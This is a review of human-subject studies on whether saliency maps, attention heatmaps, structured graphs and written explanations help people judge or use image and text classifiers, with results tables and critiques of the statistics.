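Shitole and colleagues divided 60 students into three groups of 20. One group saw the graphs, another saw Grad-CAM maps and the third saw I-GOS maps, which mark the region whose removal most reduces the network's confidence. Each question showed two versions of a picture with different parts hidden and asked which would make the network more confident of its original answer. Students with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5 expected from guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the same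 research group, reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% without an explanation to 86%. Both heatmaps lowered average accuracy slightly, but not significantly.

However, the test strongly favoured the graphs. Participants answered questions about what happens when parts of a picture are hidden, and a graph gives worked examples of this for the same picture, with the confidence scores shown. The exact versions in the question were not in the graph, but similar ones were. The researchers also used pictures in which several regions were sufficient, where a single heatmap leaves out the most. The result is good evidence that people can use worked examples to answer such questions, but weaker evidence of how the graphs would compare with heatmaps on a task that resembled neither.

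The graph's presentation also mattered a great deal. An early version didn't help, although people spent 140% more time on questions with the graph than on questions without an explanation. They spent much of that time matching the squares in the question to those in the graph. The researchers then let people click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph, which raised accuracy from 66% to 86% and cut response times by 30%. People still needed about 70% more time than with a heatmap.

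Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked 43 people with machine-learning experience whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. In another task, closer to a developer's work, participants compared two models. One detected buses and trains. The other was supposed to do the same, but had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks because its training labels were wrong. Participants mainly had to say which model was more likely to be right about a particular image. Some saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, and others saw "oracle" maps, artificial ones that the researchers designed to point to the answer.

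No map led to a significant improvement on either task. In the choice between models, people were right 67.8% of the time without maps and 75.6% of the time with oracle maps throughout. With SmoothGrad, accuracy was 80.0% when people saw the maps only in practice and 48.9% when they also saw them in the test. This difference is probably so large because the groups were small, with 43 people spread over seven conditions. The 95% interval for the benefit of the oracle maps runs from about −5 to +21 points, so the study can't rule out a large benefit.

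In their written comments, five of the 12 people with oracle maps noted that one model mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with one of the six without maps. But participants interpreted the oracle maps in very different ways, and nobody had told them the rule behind the highlighting. A heatmap that contains the answer can still be hard to use if people have to work out for themselves how to read it.

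### Explanations in words

For text, researchers have moved towards written explanations, which can give reasons as well as identify the relevant words. Carton and colleagues suggested trying them with moderators after attention highlights failed to improve judgements of toxic comments. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 crowdworkers moderate 30 social media posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. For each post, participants chose one of four actions, from allowing it to blocking it.

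One group had no explanation, and another saw only the name of the group the post targeted. The other two read a short explanation of what prejudice the post implied or why it was harmless. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, wrote the explanations for one of these groups, and two of the researchers wrote them for the other.

| Explanation | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | Easy | All posts |
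|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Written by experts | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

The experts' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on harmless ones that looked toxic. The machine-written explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts but lowered it by about as much on the harmless ones, so overall accuracy didn't change. The 2.4-point gain could also be chance, because each person judged only ten posts of each kind and, with about 113 people per group, the standard error of the difference is at least 2 points.

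The machine-written explanations failed because many of them were wrong. Only 60% of the explanations for subtly toxic posts correctly identified the post as toxic. When GPT-3.5 described a joke about incest in Alabama as a harmless joke about two websites, 39.8% of participants who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation. Newer models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly classified 80% of the subtly toxic posts.

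The experts, however, were always right, and their explanations more or less stated the answer. A moderator who reads that a post "implies that women are physically weak" learns that the post is prejudiced. Part of the gain may therefore come from people following good advice. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that they can tell good explanations from bad ones. All three kinds of explanation also added about four seconds per post to the 10.6 seconds that people needed without one.

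Zhang and colleagues didn't test highlights, so their experiment doesn't show that written explanations work better than heatmaps. Carton and colleagues found that highlights made people faster when the model's prediction was visible, whereas written explanations made them slower. Zhang and colleagues see the extra time as a sign of more careful thought.

### Questions about the model and questions about the image

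These experiments differ in their tasks, models, maps and participants, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. To find out, Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 image-based experiments from 52 publications. Müller included only experiments that used a real neural network and real saliency maps and measured how well people did a task, which excluded studies that collected only ratings of trust or clarity. Müller did not exclude experiments with weak methods, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

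Grad-CAM appeared in 57.4% of the experiments and SmoothGrad in 20.6%. The review also includes some of the visual question answering experiments that displayed attention weights, but they are a small part of the total.

Of the 68 experiments, 47 had a control condition without explanations. Heatmaps had a positive effect in 26 of these (55.3%), no effect in 33 (70.2%) and a negative effect in 14 (29.8%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because one experiment could have different results in different conditions or on different measures. They therefore don't give the overall chance that a heatmap will help, but they do show that heatmaps sometimes help and sometimes don't.

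Müller found a clearer pattern after separating questions about the model from questions about the image. When people predicted the model's answers or looked for its faults, heatmaps mostly helped when the model was wrong. When people classified the image themselves with the model's help, heatmaps helped only when the model was right.

How a heatmap affects people's judgement depends on the task. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a dog "wolf" because there is snow in the background. For someone judging the model, a highlight on the snow is a useful warning, especially because the dog may be so easy to recognise that they wouldn't expect a mistake. For someone looking for a tumour, a highlight helps if it marks the tumour but misleads if it marks healthy tissue. Müller describes an experiment by Sayres and colleagues (2019) in which heatmaps made doctors more accurate when a disease was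 present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

Even an uninformative map would produce the second half if it made people agree with the model more often.

Heatmaps can be unhelpful when the model looks in the right place but still gets the answer wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), whose work Müller also covers, ran three experiments in which people predicted a model's answers. Heatmaps helped when the model had learned a biased shortcut and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when it confused two similar species of fox, because the maps for its right and wrong answers looked almost the same. Ray and colleagues found the same problem with attention heatmaps for questions about images.

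Heatmaps have the most consistent support as a way to find shortcuts. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays that was using printed characters at the edge of some images. A detailed map from iGOS++, a later version of I-GOS, revealed this, but a coarse Grad-CAM map highlighted only the chest. Removing the characters made the network work much better on new data. However, Müller reports that participants with maps did not fully reject biased models, and that experienced developers sometimes stopped searching after finding one apparent fault.

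Heatmaps rarely improved people's own classification of images. The main exception was training, where people used heatmaps to learn to distinguish similar categories and then did better on a test. A related method from the research group behind the structured attention graphs splits a network's decision into a few learned features and shows a heatmap for each. It raised people's accuracy at distinguishing similar seagulls from 56% to 72%. It didn't help with four types of breast cancer cells, because people quickly learned to recognise those almost as well as the network did.

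Müller also found that heatmaps did worse than an alternative or an extended version in 76% of the 25 experiments that compared them. Combinations that showed both where the model looked and what it recognised there did especially well. But 76% probably overstates the advantage of these other explanations, because researchers often designed the experiments to show the strengths of their own new method, as in the test of structured attention graphs.

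### Finding defects and lung lesions

Müller expected heatmaps to help when people search an image for a target, because psychologists already knew that accurate visual cues help with such searches. But the review had to leave out the relevant experiments on saliency maps because they had introduced the model and its heatmap together, so nobody could tell which had helped. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem with two preregistered experiments in which everyone saw the same score from the same model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. The heatmaps came from post-hoc methods, which take a finished prediction and estimate which regions of the image it depended on.

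The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory, where 48 workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components. In the second, 113 American radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of defective products (or X-rays with lesions) that people identified and the percentage of faultless products (or X-rays without lesions) that they passed, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%.

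| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for factory workers (95% interval about 3 to 12) and by 4.7 points for radiologists (about 1 to 8), without slowing either group down. The factory result is the best evidence that a heatmap can help people rely on a model appropriately, because workers followed more of the model's right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong predictions grew from about 80 to 96 points.

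Several features of the factory task probably made this possible. A defect is in one place, so most of the task is finding where to look. The workers knew the products and had a picture of a faultless one beside each image, so they could immediately check whether a component was really missing from a highlighted spot. They also had only 35 minutes for all 200 images, which left little time to search each one thoroughly. Finally, the model performed very well on its own, scoring 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score for each image did considerably worse, partly because they overruled it when it was right. A heatmap that showed them the reason for a low score could prevent many of those mistakes.

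The radiologists' results fit Müller's pattern more closely. With heatmaps, they followed more of the model's right predictions but also more of its wrong ones, and the difference in how often they followed each grew only from about 30 to 33 points. A highlighted shadow on an X-ray is harder to check than a missing component, and the radiologists had no lesion-free picture of the same chest to compare it with.

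Radiologists with heatmaps did better only on X-rays without lesions. The published averages imply that radiologists without heatmaps saw a lesion in about 32% of these X-rays, and those with heatmaps in about 23%. Both groups found the same share of real lesions. A hospital that adopted such heatmaps could therefore expect fewer unnecessary follow-up examinations, but not fewer missed lesions.

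## Do readers take from the highlighting what it is meant to say?

People can misread a heatmap even when it displays the model's scores correctly. Suppose a model gives "dull" and "terrible" equal attention weights, and the heatmap gives them the same shade. A reader might still decide that "terrible" mattered more because it is the longer word. A more faithful heatmap would not fix this error. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Im and colleagues, whose participants interpreted artificial maps in very different ways even though the maps pointed to the answer.

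Readers mostly judge a word's importance to the model by its colour, but the word's length, its neighbours and other irrelevant features also affect their judgment. The experiments that measured this coloured words using random numbers or importance scores other than attention weights. The results probably apply to attention heatmaps to some extent, because readers see only the colours, but real attention weights may form different patterns. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) did display attention weights in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, but they asked medical experts how useful the highlights were, not how they interpreted them.

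### The same shade, different ratings

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences, with the words in shades of red. The researchers presented the shading as an explanation from a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

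The researchers chose the shades at random for each participant, so a word's colour had no connection with its length or meaning. If long words get higher ratings than short words of the same shade, the difference must come from the readers. The analysis covered 7,442 ratings and accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others.

Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other features made a significant difference at any given shade:

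- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may make them look more important.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, probably because participants would have relied on those words themselves.
- Words got lower ratings in longer sentences, and when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session.

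Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, plots these effects on a continuous scale where one rating point is about 2 units. Changing the highlighting from white to full red moves a rating by about 10 units (five points), while each of the other features moves it by about 1 unit (half a point) or less.

Participants' comments support these explanations. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 points, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Another ranked the shades within a sentence and chose ratings to match. Some people treated very pale words as if they had no colour. This could be a problem for attention heatmaps because attention weights sum to one, so most of them are small in a long text.

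Attention weights are relative, so it is sensible to judge a word against the rest of its sentence. Doing so becomes a mistake when people compare words from different texts. The average attention weight in a 40-word text is a quarter of that in a 10-word text, so the longer text looks paler on a fixed colour scale. If readers also give lower ratings to words in longer sentences, length lowers the ratings of those words both directly and through the paler colour.

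Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again using random shades. In a third experiment, 60 people rated words in English reviews displayed with integrated gradients from a real classifier. The table shows which features significantly affected ratings.

| Feature | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, integrated gradients |
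|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Time in the session | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

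Only colour and word length had an effect every time. Because so many features were tested, one or two of the other results could be due to chance. The experiment with integrated gradients was also more likely to miss small effects, because participants saw the ordinary colours on only 50 of their 150 sentences.

Some effects were larger in German. The plotted range for word length is equivalent to almost one and a half rating points, including the margin of error. Words in all capitals got about one point more than lower-case words of the same shade. Expressions of time, such as "today", got about one point more than punctuation marks, perhaps because dates and times matter when people check facts themselves.

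A half-point shift could change which of two similarly coloured words a reader considers more important, but it would not make a pale word seem dark. Such a shift is probably too small to explain why heatmaps so often fail to help people predict a model's answers. The experiments also didn't test whether people who misread a heatmap make worse predictions.

### The influence of neighbouring words

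People read words in phrases, but a heatmap colours each word separately, so if "New" is dark and "York" is pale, a reader may think "York" mattered more than its shade indicates. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 Wikipedia sentences, which contain many names and fixed phrases. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a language model. Neither group saw attention weights.

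When the shades were random, readers' ratings of a word shifted towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a dark word than beside a pale one. Psychologists call these effects assimilation and contrast, and have found both in other kinds of judgement. In Schuff's plots, the effect within phrases spans about 1 unit, or roughly half a rating point if the scale is similar to the one for the earlier English experiment.

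In the SHAP group, only the word on the right had a significant effect, and only within phrases (p = 0.01). With random shades, this was the only type of neighbour without a significant effect (p = 0.58). Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because neighbouring words' SHAP scores are related to each other, whereas random shades are not. Chance may also have played a part, since each experiment tested four types of neighbour and two of the three significant results with random shades were borderline (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049). The evidence that neighbours affect ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence about which ones do, and attention weights could produce yet another pattern. Word length affected ratings in both groups.

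Colouring whole phrases might avoid some of these effects. Norkute and colleagues did something similar for legal editors by smoothing attention weights over five-word windows, but a fixed window also blends the weights of words from different phrases.

### Adjusted colours and bars

Schuff and colleagues also tested two remedies in the experiment with integrated gradients. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with adjusted colours and 50 with bars.

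To adjust the colours, the researchers used the statistical model they had fitted to the ratings of random shades. The model predicted how important each word would seem to readers, and how important the same shade would seem in a neutral context. A program then made a word slightly paler if readers were likely to overrate it and slightly darker if they were likely to underrate it. The program went through each sentence many times, because changing one word's shade changes how the others look by comparison.

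The bar display showed the scores in an area separate from the text, so a long word got no more colour than a short one. The top and bottom of the area marked the highest and lowest possible scores.

With bars, the estimated effect of word length was almost zero. But participants still rated a word lower when other words in the sentence had higher scores, which the researchers had expected the fixed scale to prevent.

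The adjusted colours did not work as well. Word length still distorted ratings, though in a different way. Ratings no longer rose over the session, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success, but the rise with ordinary colours wasn't significant in this experiment either (p = 0.26). The adjustment also seems to have created new distortions, because ratings now depended significantly on sentence length, positive or negative meaning and capital letters, none of which had a significant effect with ordinary colours. This may be because the researchers derived the adjustment from random shades and then applied it to real scores. The method can also give two words with equal scores different colours.

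### Too much colour or too little

The choice of display affects how people read maps on images, too. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, divided 90 people into three groups of 30. One group saw heatmaps, another contour lines, and the third masks that marked each part of the image as important or unimportant. The maps came from Grad-CAM, not attention weights. For each of 60 images, participants saw nine versions of one map with different settings, such as a higher or lower cut-off, and selected those that captured a particular object well.

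When a map barely overlapped the object, the type of display made little difference. As the overlap increased, people accepted more versions with heatmaps and contour lines than with masks. For the same map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps while another accepted only three masks. A viewer can discount faint colour around the bear in a heatmap, but a mask doesn't show which areas are faint and which are strong. A designer can therefore make the same map seem more or less accurate by changing the display.

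Participants also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little (3.59 versus 2.41 out of nine). This tolerance could be a problem because the extra area may show that the model relied on the background, as when a model labelled a dog "wolf" and the map highlighted the snow behind it. A viewer who accepts such a map as a good map of the dog could miss this. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants what they concluded about the model, so it is unclear how often this happens.

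### What medical experts thought of attention highlights

Carvallo and colleagues tested attention highlights on Epistemonikos, a database of medical research. Five medical experts each classified 200 articles by type, such as systematic reviews and randomised trials. XLNet, a transformer-based language model, suggested a type for each article, and the interface showed the model's probability for that type.

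The highlights showed attention weights from XLNet's last layer, averaged over its heads. Experts saw them as background colour, as text brightness (important words were darker), as bars under the words, or not at all. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the probability had been.

Participants in Carvallo and colleagues' study gave the highlights low ratings. Average ratings for different types of article ranged from 2.09 to 2.58 for background colour, from 2.03 to 2.34 for text brightness and from 1.57 to 1.75 for bars. The probability received an average rating of more than 4 for every type of article, regardless of the display. XLNet had an F1 score of 0.97 in a separate test, so its suggestions were probably very reliable, which may have left little for the highlights to add.

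The experts also rated their workload with each display. Lower scores are better, except for performance, where Carvallo and colleagues treat higher scores as better.

| | No highlights | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.1 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Physical demand | 25.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Time pressure | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| Effort | 49.7 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
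| Frustration | 27.8 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 49.4 |
| Own performance | 61.6 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 59.1 |

Background colour had the lowest scores for demand, time pressure and effort. But the experts felt least frustrated and most successful without highlights, possibly because they already knew the plain interface. These differences are very uncertain. Most of the standard deviations are between 20 and 30 points, so with five people, most averages have a standard error of roughly 9 to 13 points. No difference between background colour and no highlights is larger than that. Comparing each expert's own scores across displays would be more precise, but Carvallo and colleagues report no such test.

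The differences in helpfulness ratings were statistically significant, but the test apparently treated all the ratings as independent, even though they came from only five people. One or two experts who particularly disliked bars could have produced much of the result.

The study also can't show whether the highlights helped. Carvallo and colleagues report how useful the experts found them, but not how accurately or quickly the experts classified articles with each display. The experts saw only highlights based on attention weights, so they might have disliked highlights from any source.

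Bars received low ratings even though people can usually judge lengths more precisely than colours. An expert who wants to know whether an article describes a randomised trial needs to find the relevant phrase, which colour makes stand out, and doesn't need exact values. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) similarly distinguishes highlights, which guide attention within a text, from bars, which allow accurate estimates but are hard to interpret without reference points.

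This may also explain why bars did better in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues. Their participants judged the importance of one word in a sentence of at most 11 words, with a fixed scale for comparison, whereas the medical experts had to read whole abstracts with a bar under each word. A display that helps people read individual scores accurately may get in the way of reading a long text.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), most participants had a negative view of word highlighting as an explanation of why a system had judged a review to be fake or genuine. They suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why each one mattered. A designer could easily hide the words with low attention weights, but would need another source for the notes, because the weights don't show why a word mattered.

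## Would a more faithful or more human-like heatmap help more?

If heatmaps often fail to help, a developer could try making them more faithful, so that they highlight what determined the output, or more plausible, so that they highlight what a person would give as the reason.

The two aims conflict when a model and a person use different evidence. Suppose a classifier has learned that one studio's films tend to get bad reviews, and it calls a review negative because the review mentions that studio. A faithful heatmap would highlight the studio's name, which looks odd but could warn the reader that the model relies on it. A human-like heatmap would highlight a word like "dull", and the reader would have no reason to suspect a problem.

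In an artificial task, people did much worse when the heatmap was badly wrong, but even a completely correct heatmap helped only some of them. With real models, automatic faithfulness scores have been poor predictors of which heatmaps help. People prefer more human-like heatmaps, but researchers who measured accuracy found no benefit.

### Moving the highlight

With a real model, researchers rarely know exactly which parts of the input determined an output, so they can't set a heatmap's faithfulness to a chosen level. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the model. They generated randomly varying curves, then added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place in each. The random variation produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

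The researchers told participants that an AI was classifying the curves and showed them a heatmap of the region behind each decision. For some groups, they shifted the heatmap sideways so that it only partly covered the peak or valley. The 200 participants predicted the AI's class for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The heatmap was visible throughout, but its position was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the answer. People still had to look at the highlighted part of the curve and know what to look for.

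| Overlap between heatmap and important region | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points in accuracy to a gain of 1.7. At 70% overlap, accuracy was 14.6 points lower than at 100% (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). At 55%, it was only 1.9 points lower than at 70%.

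Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100%. However, people at 70% were only about 4 points better than guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Above 70%, the averages rise by similar amounts at each step (8.1 and 6.6 points), which fits a steady improvement as well as it fits a sudden one.

Scores also varied widely between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. More correct heatmaps mainly increased the number of people who could predict the AI well.

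More than half of the people with a perfect heatmap still didn't reach 16. When asked what pattern the AI used, some described only the heatmap, saying for example that it "focused on the hot areas". Even among the 23 who did well, nine described the wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the pattern, or found the pattern hard to put into words.

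### Do attention weights behave the same way?

The experiment shows that correctness can matter a great deal, but it didn't use a real model or attention weights. Its incorrect heatmaps always highlighted an area slightly to one side of the right place. An attention heatmap can be wrong in other ways, for example by putting most of the colour on the first token or spreading it thinly over the whole text.

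Attention weights have no obvious place on the same scale either, because a weak correlation with gradients, as in the 2019 dispute, doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of overlap. Jain and Wallace also found that randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. Some attention heatmaps may therefore be very unfaithful, but we can't tell from this whether people would do better with more faithful ones.

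People also had no prior knowledge to help them with the curves. Someone reading a film review can ignore a bad heatmap and judge the text, so a heatmap would probably have less effect there, whether correct or incorrect.

Finally, the invented AI was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI also pointed to the correct answer. When a real model makes a mistake, as in the "not dull" example, a faithful heatmap can point the reader to the wrong prediction.

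Hard attention allows a more direct test with a real model. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that support their predictions with excerpts, describes hard attention as faithful by construction because the classifier receives only the selected words. But in the toxic-comment experiment by Carton and colleagues, hard-attention highlights didn't measurably improve people's accuracy. Evidently, a heatmap can faithfully show which words a model used and still not help, perhaps because it doesn't show how the model used them.

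### Faithfulness scores and what people learn

Most researchers who develop heatmaps test them with automatic scores rather than on people. One is the deletion score, which measures how quickly a model's confidence falls as a program removes the pixels the heatmap ranks highest. A rapid fall counts as a sign of faithfulness.

Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps with better scores help people more. They recruited 1,150 people for three output-prediction tasks with image classifiers. Participants studied five images, each with the classifier's answer and a map, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. Each condition had about 30 people. One control group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the classifier.

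None of the six methods tested displays attention weights. All of them use gradients except occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests.

| Map shown during practice | Husky or wolf | Two kinds of leaf | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching regions | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
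| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradients multiplied by pixel values | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

On the husky and wolf task, where the classifier had learned to judge by the background, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped people significantly, and Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points. On the leaf task, the methods that helped significantly were plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. On the fox task, average scores were lower with five of the six methods than without a map and practically the same with the sixth, so a sizeable benefit there is unlikely.

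The deletion score had a weak and, if anything, negative relationship with people's accuracy. Some of the maps that helped least on the first two tasks had some of the best scores. The maps were about as faithful by this measure on the fox task as on the others, so low faithfulness doesn't explain why they failed there.

This is stronger evidence against the score than against faithfulness itself. The score depends on what replaces the removed pixels, and it favours methods that use the same replacement internally. The maps also differed in more than faithfulness. As Baer and colleagues point out, comparisons of different methods can't separate the effect of a map's correctness from that of its appearance or complexity.

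Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image a classifier used but not which features it used there. A map that highlights an animal's ears doesn't show whether their width or their pointed shape mattered. The researchers also measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked, and maps helped less when the regions were more similar. These measurements come from only three pairs of categories, which also differed in other ways. But the explanation fits the experiment with curves, where many people couldn't predict the answer even with a perfect heatmap showing them exactly where to look.

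In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaires, task performance and seven mathematical scores. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. They saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, a gradient method that tends to produce outlines of objects. For each of 12 image categories, they estimated how often a network was right and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

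| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong failure predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical scores on which it came first | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Participants trusted the three kinds of map about equally and were about equally satisfied with them. Guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical scores, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage was significant when people estimated accuracy, but when they predicted failures it was significant only against LIME.

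Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from the display. The researchers laid its colours over the original photograph, while LIME's maps showed the photograph only faintly and the outlines had no photograph behind them. Every group also saw the original above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could see the colours and the objects clearly in one place. The study had no group without maps, and every group predicted failures poorly. If the network was right on more than 63% of the images, always guessing "correct" would have been at least as good.

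Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for categories whose maps had better scores. For two of the three kinds of map, better deletion scores went with better estimates, contrary to what the earlier result might suggest. But better scores on each of the other two faithfulness measures went with worse estimates for one kind of map. These relationships are less certain than their p-values suggest, because each kind of map had only 12 categories and the analysis didn't account for some categories being harder to judge.

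A developer therefore has little reason to expect a map with a better faithfulness score to be more useful. A score might still help identify badly wrong maps, but only if it measures the kind of correctness people need.

### Highlights made by people

Researchers can test the other remedy by replacing a model's heatmap with one that a person made. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and justify their answers, either by highlighting words or by writing an explanation. Another 136 people then judged whether answers were correct, with different groups seeing different explanations. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

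The machine highlights came from integrated gradients and a version of LRP, applied to BERT, rather than from attention weights. Their overlap with the human highlights was only about a fifth. To make the machine highlights look more human, the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, close to the average number that people highlighted. They told all participants that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

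| Highlights | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |

Participants rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight. They rated them 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But they did not rate the human highlights significantly higher than highlights of only the answer, which require no insight into anyone's reasoning.

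The human highlights also didn't improve decisions. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and with roughly 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit or a serious harm. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between human highlights and none runs from about −18 to +3 points.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the wrong answers came from BERT in the machine groups but from people who had misunderstood the passage in the human group. Those people also made the highlights, to justify their mistaken answers. Their answers may have been more convincing even without the highlights, so the highlights may not explain the lower accuracy in that group.

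Pafla and colleagues note that an explanation that makes a right answer more convincing can do the same for a wrong one. In one task, BERT had to find the title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as "Khagan", but BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the LRP highlights included the words "posthumously declared". A reader who checks only the highlighted words could easily take them as support for the wrong answer.

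Across all groups, including those shown written explanations or no explanation, people accepted 95% of right answers but rejected only 52% of wrong ones. Participants who found the explanations more helpful made fewer correct decisions (correlation −0.26), and so did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). These correlations fit the dilemma but don't prove that helpful explanations cause mistakes. When an AI is wrong half the time and people already accept nearly all its right answers, the additional answers that more trusting people accept will mostly be wrong, whatever the explanation. With a more accurate AI, the same trust might improve their decisions.

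### Training attention on human reasons

People can't highlight every input, but a developer can train a model to give high weights to the words or sentences that people would choose. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) compared two classifiers of film reviews. One learned its attention weights in the usual way. The other learned from 1,800 annotated reviews to weight each sentence by how likely people were to mark it as a reason for the label. Both classifiers combined the sentences using their weights and made the prediction from the result.

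Crowdworkers saw two copies of a review, each with three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classifier's label. They preferred attention weights trained on human reasons for 43% of reviews and ordinary attention weights for 20%, and rated the two as equal for 36%. In a separate comparison, they preferred ordinary attention to random sentences by 57% to 16%, so ordinary attention was already fairly plausible. For one positive review, the trained weights ranked "the performances are absolutely breathtaking" first, while ordinary attention ranked a sentence about New York society first.

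The training also raised the classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0%. The human test measured preference, not prediction or reliance. The workers always saw the label and judged only the 166 test reviews that both classifiers classified correctly, so the results can't show whether the more human-like highlights help people notice mistakes.

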